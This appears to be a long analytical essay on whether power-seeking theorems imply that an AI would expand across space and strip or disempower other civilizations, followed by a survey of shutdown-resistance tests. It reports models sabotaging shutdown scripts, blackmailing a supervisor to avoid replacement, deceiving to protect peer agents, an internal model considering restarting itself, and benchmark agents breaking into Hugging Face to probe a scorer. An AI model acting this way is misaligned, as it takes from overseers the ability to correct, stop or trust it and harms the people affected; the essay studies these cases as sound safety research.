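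Krakovna and Kramar then consider a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that during training it never visited any of the states it can now reach. Training therefore puts no limits on the rewards of those states, so shuffling them in any way still gives a goal that fits the training. If the agent could reach and keep returning to *n* states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown. That is 75% if *n* is 3 and 99% if *n* is 99.

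The agent must also be patient enough for these states to count. At γ = 0.9, a state where the agent could settle counts if it is within 22 steps, but at γ = 0.5 it must be one step away.

This result answers part of Thorstad's objection. Training that works perfectly in familiar situations may still leave an agent's goals in new ones undetermined. But Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns one of the remaining goals at random, which is the assumption Thorstad rejects. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but not at random. It carried a habit from training into a new level, and an AI trained to accept shutdown might also keep accepting it in new situations.

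Two of the theorem's other assumptions favour survival. First, rewards are never negative, so continuing to run cannot be worse than getting nothing. Second, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. The theorem would not apply to an agent that disliked most of its options, or to one that valued every moment of being off.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could reinforce goals that lead an AI to seek power. Suppose an AI has misaligned goals and expects its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. It would behave well during training to earn high rewards, and those rewards would reinforce its misaligned goals. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. If this is right, dangerous goals could be more common than they would be if goals were chosen at random.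 However, the argument assumes that the AI already has broad misaligned goals, and Thorstad doubts that capable systems would go that badly wrong.

As evidence, Thorstad describes asking OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave moral reasons. Turner makes the general point in his thesis that an AI may know what people want without acting on it. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it can recognize the moral objection, but weaker evidence of what it would do when carrying out a plan of its own.

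### How much an agent would give up for power

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true but uninteresting. For example, power is obviously useful if it means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that agents would take risks to get power. Suppose an agent could keep a position worth 0.5 to it, or gamble on a more powerful position worth 0.9, with failure worth nothing. It does best to gamble if the chance of failure is below about 44 per cent. If the more powerful position were worth only 0.51, the chance of failure would have to be below about 2 per cent. When a position is better for every goal, Tarsney can show that an agent would accept some risk to reach it, but he can't show how much, and Thorstad's catastrophic claim depends on the amount.

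Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict how random agents will choose between them. Suppose there are 10 possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1 in 4, leaving the others at 1 in 12 each.

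An agent that likes every outcome except one would rule out the bad one, because this guarantees a good result, while raising the chance of a good outcome to 1 in 4 would give it only an 11 in 12 chance of a good result. An agent that likes just one outcome would raise that outcome's chance to 1 in 4, because ruling out a different outcome would raise it only to 1 in 9. To predict which option an unknown agent will choose, we have to know whether it likes most outcomes or only a few.

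An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most agents would find this tempting, unless they could already expect most of what they want or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. His results predict much less about a world of many strong agents, where nobody can hope for such control. An AI without equals on its home planet might hope for near-absolute power there, but if strong rivals held the surrounding stars, it would have to overcome them before it could hope for the same across the galaxy.

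### Agents outside the model

Turner and colleagues' model could include a distant civilization only as part of the environment, like the ghosts in Pac-Man. Whether their theorems imply that an AI has a reason to harm that civilization depends on how the civilization affects the AI's options. If the civilization could switch the AI off for good, avoiding that would serve most goals. The AI might avoid it by attacking, hiding, keeping its distance or making peace, and the theorems do not imply that it would prefer any one of these.

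If the civilization had no such ability, destroying it could reduce the AI's options. Turner and colleagues' result suggests that a robot moving through a room with a vase will tend not to break the vase immediately, because it would lose options by doing so. Similarly, an AI can leave a harmless civilization alone and still destroy it later, but it cannot bring the civilization back after destroying it. This is only a reason to wait. If the AI has a use for the civilization's star, waiting postpones that use, and the theorem does not determine whether the options it preserves are worth the delay.

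Tarsney discusses other agents directly but informally. He imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each so deferential that they would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without having to take power from anyone else. He thinks this changes when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, because one of them can then be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot stop it. Two civilizations that wanted the same star would be in this position, unlike two that each wanted only their own. Tarsney leaves it to future research to determine when disempowering others would help with most goals.

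Distance is another difficulty, because Turner and colleagues assume that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. An AI looking at a civilization 1,000 light years away would see it as it was 1,000 years ago, and would have to guess how it had changed since. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not require a finite environment, but they do not currently see how to apply it to environments that have infinitely many states and that the agent can only partly observe.

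## Which goals would lead an AI to expand without limit

An AI that wants to survive has reason to keep copies of itself around several stars, but it doesn't need many. Suppose it has ten sites, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction in any century, and the surviving sites replace any lost ones before the next century begins. The chance that all ten fail in the same century is 0.01 to the power 10, or 1 in 10²⁰. Over a trillion years, which is ten billion centuries, the chance of losing everything is only about 1 in ten billion.

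Any fixed number of sites will eventually fail together. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) showed that something can have a real chance of surviving forever even if the number of its copies grows only with the logarithm of time. With the risks above, an AI could start with two sites, add a third after 1,000 years, a fourth after 10,000, and so on. It would have 12 sites after a trillion years, and its chance of ever losing them all would be about 0.1 per cent. An AI that wanted only to survive accidents could therefore stop expanding after a dozen star systems.

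These figures depend on the sites failing independently. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each century of an event that destroys every site at once, the risk of total loss is about 1 in 1,000 a century, however many sites there are. A flaw in the AI's software could have this effect, because every copy would contain it. Adding identical copies wouldn't reduce that risk, though adding copies with different designs might.

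A hostile rival could also threaten every site. In this case more resources might help, because the AI could use them to build defences, put some sites out of the rival's reach, or occupy territory before the rival does. How much territory is enough depends on the rival's strength, so an AI that doesn't know what it might meet can't know how much it needs. Survival therefore gives an AI a reason to expand without limit mainly if it expects rivals. Otherwise, the reason has to come from what it would do with the resources.

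### An agent that strips regions it does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) asked when an agent would leave part of the universe alone. Their model divides the universe into a finite number of regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones, and having more resources never reduces the agent's options. The agent scores each region by its final state and follows a plan that makes the total score as high as possible.

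Resources in the model include technology. For example, an agent may need a spacecraft for its actions to have any effect in a distant region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider space travel a convergent instrumental goal because an agent that reaches more regions can improve them by its own standards or use what they contain.

An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives the region the same score whatever happens there. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a region that returns all the resources it uses and produces some extra. For instance, solar panels can collect more energy than it takes to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if a cheap lunch needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle, an indifferent agent loses nothing by taking it. If the extra resources would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could achieve without them, every optimal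 plan takes resources from the region.

Another theorem covers agents that care about the region to a limited degree. If, for example, events there could change the agent's score by at most 5 points, and the region's resources would let it gain 6 points elsewhere, every optimal plan again takes resources from the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1 in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, permanently ruining it, to gain a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent is indifferent to a region of eight bits, and the other regions contain at least eight 0s, it will burn at least seven of the eight bits for energy to use elsewhere. If it cares about the region, it will still burn or set to 1 all but at most one of the bits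 there. In this model, caring about a region means having preferences about what the region should be like, and its inhabitants may not share those preferences.

The agent leaves a region alone only if stripping it would take more resources than it yields, the agent has no use for those resources, or it values the region as it is more than anything it could gain. Richer supplies elsewhere would not protect the region, because the agent could take both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this point in reply to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. The two also find it implausible that stripping Earth would take more resources than it yields, since each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

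Taking a distant planet would also use resources on the journey, but the model has no distances. Anything the agent gains in one region is available everywhere at the next step. A real AI would probably use much of another galaxy's material there, because bringing it home would take millions of years. The model also assumes that the agent plans perfectly, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their model can represent self-preservation and competing agents only crudely.

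In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds it unsurprising that agents treat badly what they do not care about. When an agent does care about a region, how it treats that region depends on how much weight it gives it, and Thorstad expects designers to give a large weight to the region where humans live. Doing the same for civilizations in unknown locations would be harder, because designers would have to make the AI value any inhabited region it found, in a way that suited the inhabitants. Thorstad also suggests limiting how much value an agent can get from any amount of resources, which would make harming a region to gain resources less attractive.

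### Four agents and another galaxy

Suppose an AI controls a galaxy of 100 billion stars. It could use up 100 of them in an attempt to take over another galaxy of the same size, with a 50 per cent chance of success.

The value an AI gets may be proportional to the number of stars it has, for example if it wants as many puppet shows as possible. The attempt then uses 100 stars and gains 50 billion on average, so the AI would make it even if the chance of success were only slightly better than 1 in a billion. The same would be true if it already had a million galaxies, so it would stop only when it could reach no more galaxies.

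If an AI wants only to keep a single garden in bloom, and one star supplies everything the garden needs, then its goal is satiable, meaning that limited resources can satisfy it fully or almost fully. Another galaxy would add nothing to the garden, so the AI has no reason to send a probe there. But with so many stars to spare, it also has no reason not to send one, so other civilizations could not count on it to stay away.

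Other satiable goals can get ever closer to being fully satisfied without getting there. For example, an AI might value having N stars at 1 − 1/N. With 100 billion stars, it would be within one part in 100 billion of the maximum, and a second galaxy would halve the remaining gap. Losing 100 stars would widen the gap by only about a billionth of its size, so the AI would still accept the offer if nothing else counted against it.

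But almost any drawback could keep the nearly satisfied AI at home. If the expedition had a 1 in 100 billion chance of starting a war in which the AI lost everything, it would do better not to go. The AI that wants puppet shows would still go, because the same risk would lose it only one star on average. A very slight preference for leaving other galaxies alone would also stop the nearly satisfied AI.

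This works only if all of the AI's goals are satiable, or if something else counts against expansion. Otherwise, a goal without limits could determine how the AI uses nearly all its resources, even if the AI gives that goal little weight. For example, an AI that cared mostly about its garden and slightly about the number of puppet shows could reserve one star for the garden and use everything else it could reach for the shows.

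An AI that maximizes its probability of success could keep expanding even if its task is small. If its only aim were to keep a garden going for a trillion years, one star would supply all the materials, but the chance of success would never reach 100 per cent. Another galaxy could provide more backups, or more protection against dangers the AI had not thought of, and the AI would have no other use for the resources. It would keep expanding as long as this reduced the chance of failure by any amount. It would stop if expansion created more danger than it removed, for instance by making enemies. Designers could also give the goal a limit by counting a 99.9 per cent chance of success as enough, as in Bostrom's paperclip example.

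Finally, suppose the AI wants as many stars as possible but discounts the future at 1 per cent a year. A gain 1,000 years away keeps only about 1/20,000 of its value. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away. Even if a probe could travel at the speed of light, the present value of the whole galaxy, measured in stars, would be a decimal with more than 10,000 zeros after the point, so the AI would not send a probe there if it had any sooner use for the materials.

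But the same AI might fill its own galaxy. If it could reach a nearby star and put it to use within 50 years, the star would keep about 60 per cent of its value, which could easily justify sending a probe. Its copy there would then face a similar choice about the next star. A constant discount rate reduces the value of a later step's gains and of the resources it uses by the same factor, so if the copy finds the step worthwhile when it takes it, the original AI would too. Discounting therefore limits the length of each jump but not the total distance, and the AI can keep going until it reaches a gap that is too wide.

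In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković expect advanced civilizations to discount future benefits very little. People discount partly because they may not live to enjoy a later benefit, and a civilization that has removed most threats to itself has less reason to worry about this. An AI that discounts only the time it experiences could also switch itself off during the journey to Andromeda and treat the new galaxy as an almost immediate gain.

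### Reasons to stay at home

Distance makes some goals harder to pursue. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a message would take 326 million years to cross a civilization that filled a supercluster, a very large group of galaxies. An AI that valued knowledge shared by everyone would gain little from colonies that could not take part. The delay would not matter to an AI that valued happiness or beauty, since these can exist in one place without contact with others. The expansion of the universe will eventually cut clusters of galaxies off from each other, so an AI that needed contact would have little reason to expand beyond the galaxies that gravity will hold together, though there could be a great many of them.

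An AI also has to consider whether its copies will keep its goal. If each generation of colonies had a 0.1 per cent chance of changing its goal, there would be a 63 per cent chance that a given line of colonies had changed after 1,000 generations. The original AI would then have created a rival with technology as good as its own. If it valued its safety more than what the colonies could achieve, it might decide not to send any.

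Careful copying could reduce this risk. An AI could store its goal in five places, compare them regularly and correct any that disagreed with the majority. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of an error in a particular bit between checks, the majority would be wrong about that bit only about once in 100,000 checks. *AGI and lock-in* argues more broadly that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as wide as a person's, would make it feasible to preserve detailed goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Storage errors are probably easier to prevent than changes in interpretation. Two copies of the AI could keep the same written goal and still come to interpret it differently after long experience in different places. Once a changed copy has left, its new goal may drive it to expand even faster, so although goal drift gives an AI a reason not to start expanding,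 it can't be relied on to stop an expansion already under way.

Waiting for a colder universe might also seem like an alternative to expansion. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, known as Landauer's limit, is proportional to the temperature at which the computer gives off its heat. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin (3 degrees above absolute zero). According to Sandberg and colleagues, its temperature will level off at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in about 1.4 trillion years. An AI that saved its energy until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits with it. They estimate that the mass of Earth could then power more computation than burning the entire observable universe could today. They call this wait *aestivation*, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

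An AI with a satiable goal might stay at home with the matter it already had, though Sandberg and colleagues consider this risky because others may be expanding. In their hypothesis, civilizations first expand to secure as much material as possible, then wait, leaving machines to guard it. The machines might confine younger civilizations by preventing them from launching self-replicating probes. These civilizations might keep their suns in the meantime, since a typical star radiates away less than 0.1 per cent of its mass and the guards would lose little by letting it burn.

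In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Bennett, Hanson and Riedel reject the physical argument for waiting. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of a computer's memory and into something else. They argue that Sandberg and colleagues wrongly assume the disorder has to go into the background radiation, where the energy needed depends on the temperature. The universe today has many other places to put it, such as pairs of objects at different temperatures. An AI could use these to erase just as many bits now as later.

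On this account, an AI gains from waiting only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the temperature differences and other sources of order within it. Bennett and colleagues add that even inert matter would be useful then. An AI could build insulated containers from it, trap background radiation inside, and run engines on the difference between the cold radiation and its own warmer material. The cooling of the universe would then give the AI another reason to take as much matter as possible. Bennett and colleagues also warn that a more realistic cosmological model might remove the benefit of waiting even at that late stage. Their criticism seems right about the present universe, where usable temperature differences are plentiful. Aestivation was in any case mostly a reason to delay using resources after taking them.

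A civilization might not need so much energy, however. In a 2024 study described by Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, Ravi Kopparapu of NASA and colleagues imagined 30 billion people with a high standard of living using solar power, and found that they would need far less energy than their planet receives from its star. Kopparapu suggests that civilizations may settle their own system and perhaps a few nearby ones without ever spanning a galaxy. The study is a good reason not to assume that energy use must grow forever, but it depends on people having limited needs. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose goals can be fully satisfied, but an AI that wanted as many puppet shows as possible would have a use for every additional star.

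### Selection at the frontier

Even if most colonies chose to stay where they were, the few that kept expanding could eventually outnumber them. Suppose only one of 1,000 colonies keeps expanding, and the number of its descendants doubles every 1,000 years. After 20,000 years, there would be about a million of them, compared with the 999 colonies that stayed put.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) develops this idea into an economic model. Colonists send out "seeds", which settle at "oases" such as stars, grow there and send out seeds of their own. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis before reaching it. Under these assumptions, the colonists at the leading edge will eventually be those that move forward at the highest average speed they can sustain.

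For example, suppose a colony could spend 1,000 years preparing a million seeds, of which 1,000 would survive, or 100 years preparing 1,000 seeds, of which one would survive. A patient colony would have far more descendants, but a hasty colony's descendants would reach the next empty oasis first. After many generations, only the hasty would be left at the front. In Hanson's model, selection there favors colonies that maximize distance per generation divided by time per generation, provided that each colony founds at least one successor on average. At the front, the average is exactly one, because if colonies founded more, some could give up the extra descendants for more speed and pull ahead.

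Goal drift weakens several of the reasons for restraint. An AI might send out colonies with satiable goals, but if those goals drifted, the colonies that came to favor expansion would dominate the frontier. Light-speed delay would also make it harder for the original AI to call them back. The aims of whoever began the expansion might then be a poor guide to the aims of the colonists that other civilizations eventually met.

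The model applies less well to a single AI that copies itself reliably. Hanson himself argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the outcome depends on how strongly the colonists coordinate. If every copy kept the same goal and instructions, selection would have no differences to act on. *Space races* adds that colonists in the 1998 model move in short hops, over many generations in which their behaviour can change. A civilization that jumped directly to distant galaxies would go through few generations and much less selection. Reliable copying would therefore preserve an AI's original goals, whether they were modest or unlimited.

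Hanson's fast colonists take only the resources that quickly produce more seeds, so they might use a planet's surface and leave most of its star's material alone. He expects them to miss some oases entirely. Slower colonists might follow to use what the first wave had left, so a civilization that the first wave had passed by could still lose its star later. Hanson notes that a second wave travelling from the same place at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would have covered less than half as much volume at any given time.

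## What tests of present AI systems show about self-preservation

Premise 3 is that real AI systems will resemble the planners in these models. Nobody can test a superintelligence, but since 2025 several groups have tested whether existing language models will let people shut them down. In the best-known experiment, three leading models kept themselves running in about nine trials out of ten.

At least five things could produce such a figure. The model may be trying to finish its task, which shutdown would prevent. Its instructions may not make clear which order takes priority. It may be imitating stories in its training data in which an AI refuses to die. It may have recognized that it is being tested and be responding as it thinks the test requires. Or it may prefer to go on existing. More than one of these can be true.

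### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran that experiment. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had 13 models solve maths problems, which the models requested one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

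Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had a task and nothing indicated that shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. The runs in which Palisade also told the models to comply with shutdown are more informative. Resistance fell to 0 per cent of runs in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told to comply even at the expense of its task. Telling it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced this to 2 per cent.

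Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a different figure, reporting that Grok 4's resistance to shutdown rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter instructions. Palisade varied the instruction's wording and position in the prompt, so the two figures may come from different prompts.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* looked for the cause by rebuilding the test and running Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 times in each version. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it immediately made the request that triggered the shutdown.

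| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Finish the tasks (no instruction about shutdown) | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but we will also wipe you and install a newer model | 100% |
| Finish the tasks first, then shut down | 100% |

Under this strict definition, saving its results or handing in its answers early also counted as failing to comply, so the 7 per cent in the first row doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. In the second version, though, some of the failures were attempts to disable the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three versions, in about 500 runs each.

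A perfect score in 1,000 runs doesn't rule out rare resistance. A model that resisted once in 500 runs on average would have about a 14 per cent chance of not resisting in any of 1,000 runs. The Google DeepMind team accepts that more runs, or a modified test, might produce resistance again. In the team's version of the test, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the team's own wording.

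The team also checked Gemini's written reasoning for signs that it treated the shutdown message as a trick. In the first version, the reasoning raised the possibility that the message was part of the real challenge in a third of the non-compliant runs. In the second version, it did so in 89 per cent of them. Only 16 per cent of runs in the second version were non-compliant, so non-compliant runs that didn't mention this possibility made up fewer than 2 per cent of that version's runs. Treating the message as a trick may not have caused the non-compliance, but a model that takes the shutdown for a puzzle may well try to solve it.

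Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that this test gives little evidence that models value survival as an end in itself. They allow that models may have a mild preference for it, but the wording of the instructions affects the results too much for this test to measure that preference. They see the behaviour mainly as an accident risk, where unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

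A commenter on their post thought this missed the interesting part. In the commenter's reading, the AI realizes that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but does not consider this enough reason to override an explicit order. One of the researchers replied that the models' reasoning was narrow because it was about finishing one particular task. The researcher would call the tendency general only if training had led a model to protect itself whenever it had the choice. The commenter thought the distinction was unnecessary because the same reasoning applies to a great many tasks.

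The commenter seems right that premise 3 doesn't need a general tendency. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems behaves like Omohundro's chess robot. But premise 3 also depends on how strong the reason to avoid shutdown is compared with everything else that influences the system. In the models that Google DeepMind tested, a clear instruction outweighed that reason.

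Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, found a similar pattern in a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after being warned of imminent shutdown. The rate dropped to 2 per cent when Fangcun told the model to allow the shutdown. The researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution".

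In a separate long-running task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, although it had instructions not to interfere with that program. Nothing was threatening to shut the model down, so a preference for survival can't easily explain this behavior, which is closer to taking a resource.

Fangcun cautioned that the model often appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated, which could bias the results in either direction. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than usual to pass, or it may treat the shutdown as an obstacle it is supposed to get around.

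### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" gave models the chance to do more serious harm. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the study placed 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies in simulated businesses. Each model worked as an autonomous email agent with a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing. The study then created situations in which the model could achieve its goal, or avoid shutdown, only through misconduct. In the scenario that Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

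LawAI writes that essentially every model was willing to attempt blackmail, espionage and even murder to avoid replacement or shutdown. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how people respond to descriptions of AI, includes a version of Anthropic's write-up that is more cautious than LawAI's account. In that version, models from every major provider tested showed some willingness to do harm, but Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

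The LessWrong post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* mentions two findings that make these results harder to dismiss than Palisade's. Some models used blackmail when the only threat was replacement, with no conflict over their goal, and some continued despite explicit safety warnings in the prompt. The post still favours unclear instructions as the explanation, partly because models complied reliably in Google DeepMind's tests.

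That inference is weak, because telling a model not to cause harm is different from telling it to accept shutdown. A model could understand the instruction not to cause harm and still give more weight to the threat of replacement. The finding about replacement doesn't establish a preference for survival either, because an email agent may predict that its work will suffer if somebody replaces it, even when nobody mentions a change of goal.

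Another problem is that an inbox containing a threat, a deadline and compromising information about the person making the threat resembles the start of a thriller. A model trained on human writing might continue the story in the usual way, or infer that researchers had planted the emails. A better comparison would keep the deadline and compromising information but have the supervisor plan to shut down an ordinary accounting program instead of the model. If the model used blackmail to protect that program, this would suggest that the plot was responsible.

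### Protecting another agent

The German trade publication etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports on a test by Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart and colleagues there and at Oxford. They gave agents no task to finish before a shutdown and asked them only to examine their environment. Across 17 models, agents sabotaged the shutdown of another agent in 38.3 per cent of runs, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) reports that 38 per cent of agents sabotaged their own shutdown, but by etailment's account the percentage refers to runs, and the agent facing shutdown was a partner.

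The Bulgarian news report *ИИ иска право на самозащита* describes AI agents that altered shutdown scripts or deleted important files. Some discussed how to conceal this. They spoke of a right to self-defence, and one called its partner's shutdown attempted murder because the partner would lose data connected with its identity and memory. The researchers stressed that this does not mean the agents are conscious.

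An agent without a task has none to protect, so the first explanation fails here unless the agent invented one. The talk of murder and self-defence would fit imitation, since human writing about threatened minds is full of such language. But people also use dramatic language about things they care about, so we can't tell from the agents' words why they acted.

Sabotage was more common in variations of the test where the shutdown seemed more final or more agents took part. It was less common when the partner was a stranger or when the environment presented shutdown as routine. Forbidding interference reduced sabotage but did not eliminate it. Giving the agents an unrelated task stopped it almost completely, though the rate rose again if doing the task would trigger the shutdown.

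The effect of the unrelated task counts against a strong preference for keeping the partner alive, because an agent with that preference would still act on it when given other work. It seems more likely that an idle agent looks for something to do and responds to the one striking event in its surroundings. If so, the 38.3 per cent figure may be a poor guide to ordinary use, where agents usually have work. The return of sabotage when the task triggers the shutdown fits this explanation less well, although such a task also draws the agent's attention back to the shutdown.

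Google DeepMind's models also had no work left in the last version of the test, and they shut down every time. The results don't contradict each other, because those models were told to shut down and faced their own shutdown, not a partner's.

Computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz had already reported similar behaviour, which they called "peer preservation". Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes models using deception, data theft and sabotage to keep other models running. The experiments in *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* reproduced peer preservation inside Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two existing programming tools, so an artificial test environment is less likely to be the only cause. Other versions of the experiments explicitly told the model to comply, or made it choose between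 the other model and a human partner it trusted.

Under the earlier definition, protecting a partner counts as self-preservation only if the partner is a successor or copy with the same goals. Researchers could test whether shared goals matter by telling an agent that its partner has the same goal, has an unrelated one, or works against the agent's goal. If the agent protected only partners that shared its goal, that would fit what Bostrom and Omohundro expect. If it protected all of them equally, loyalty or imitation would be a better explanation.

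### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that a different change would remove most of the resistance.

| Explanation | Resistance should mostly disappear if |
|---|---|
| Pursuit of the task | another system is sure to finish the task equally well |
| Unclear instructions | the instructions rank shutdown above everything else |
| Imitation of text about AI | the same event appears as a dull maintenance notice |
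| Recognition of a test | the shutdown happens during ordinary work |
| A preference for survival | the system will later resume with its memory intact |

Many changes to a shutdown test have effects that either imitation of stories or a preference for survival could explain. Agents sabotaged less often in Hagendorff's routine setting, for example, but this could be because a routine shutdown is undramatic or because it suggests that somebody will soon restart the system. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing a dull notice that a system will end permanently with a dramatic farewell to a system that will restart in ten minutes. Agents should sabotage more after the farewell if they are imitating stories, and more after the notice if they care about survival.

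Researchers could also measure how much a model would give up to keep running, which the rate at which it resists shutdown does not show. Suppose a model has finished its work, and its instructions award 100 points for stopping now and 90 for continuing. A model that only maximizes points will stop. One that understands the offer and continues anyway is giving up 10 points for something other than points, and researchers could vary the difference to find the most it would give up.

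BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication carried out in a week, suggests testing whether Google DeepMind's result holds under harder conditions. Researchers would keep the clear instructions but raise the stakes of the task, make the shutdown look like a system fault, or have the user encourage the model to save its work. If resistance returned, unclear instructions could not fully explain it.

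All of these tests give the model its task in a prompt, which can also contain an order to accept shutdown, so the task and the order compete as instructions. In the argument about other civilizations, the AI has a final goal of its own, and orders matter to it only if they affect that goal. Engineers could test something closer to this case by training a model to pursue a harmless goal and then ordering it to shut down without mentioning the goal. If the model still resisted, that would be better evidence for premise 3 than the maths tests provide.

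The hardest explanation to rule out is that the model recognized the test, because any shutdown that researchers stage is a test. Evidence from ordinary work is scarce, but OpenAI disclosed one relevant case in October 2026. *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that an internal model was assisting a researcher when it read in a chat that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an outside process to restart itself, but abandoned the idea. It then wrote handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new environment.

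The model planned for its own continuation although no one had staged a threat, and it chose to ask for help. The handover notes suggest it cared at least partly about the work, but a system that wanted only to survive might also have asked, since asking was likely to succeed. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the behaviour was not misalignment, but that preparing for shutdown could make a model's other misaligned behaviour more serious.

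### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software using one specified weakness. Hugging Face's systems were real and not part of this evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did. METR measures the abilities of AI systems, and two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation.

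The benchmark's developers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Many agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a shared place where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The investigators used AI agents to classify the motives that 100 of the attackers expressed in their reasoning when they joined. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly. Avoiding shutdown was not among the seven motives METR listed. The attack was unnecessary because the attackers had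 already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they mistakenly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them.

Some agents gave up their own runs. The group needed experiments that could ruin an agent's chance of passing, and agents near the end of their computing budgets volunteered or gave in to pressure from others. One agent had a very large budget left but believed that something in its record already prevented it from passing. It noted that its usefulness might be close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another hesitated because the step was irreversible and would throw away its remaining budget. A third cancelled a risky experiment because the experiment might prevent it from passing, which it still expected to do.

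These choices would be strange for agents that valued survival for its own sake. They make more sense if the agents saw a run as worth protecting only while it could lead to a pass or help other agents get one. The first organizer of the main message board also handed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and more budget left. A researcher told METR that these agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents, so they may have acted partly from shared purpose and partly because they treated requests from their peers as instructions.

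Unclear instructions and awareness of being tested explain the break-in less well than they explain Palisade's results. In the samples METR examined, agents often acknowledged that their actions were unintended, and METR found none that thought hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another limited what it did to the company's machines. Like GPT-4o in Thorstad's tumour example, the agents could often recognize a moral objection, but most carried on anyway.

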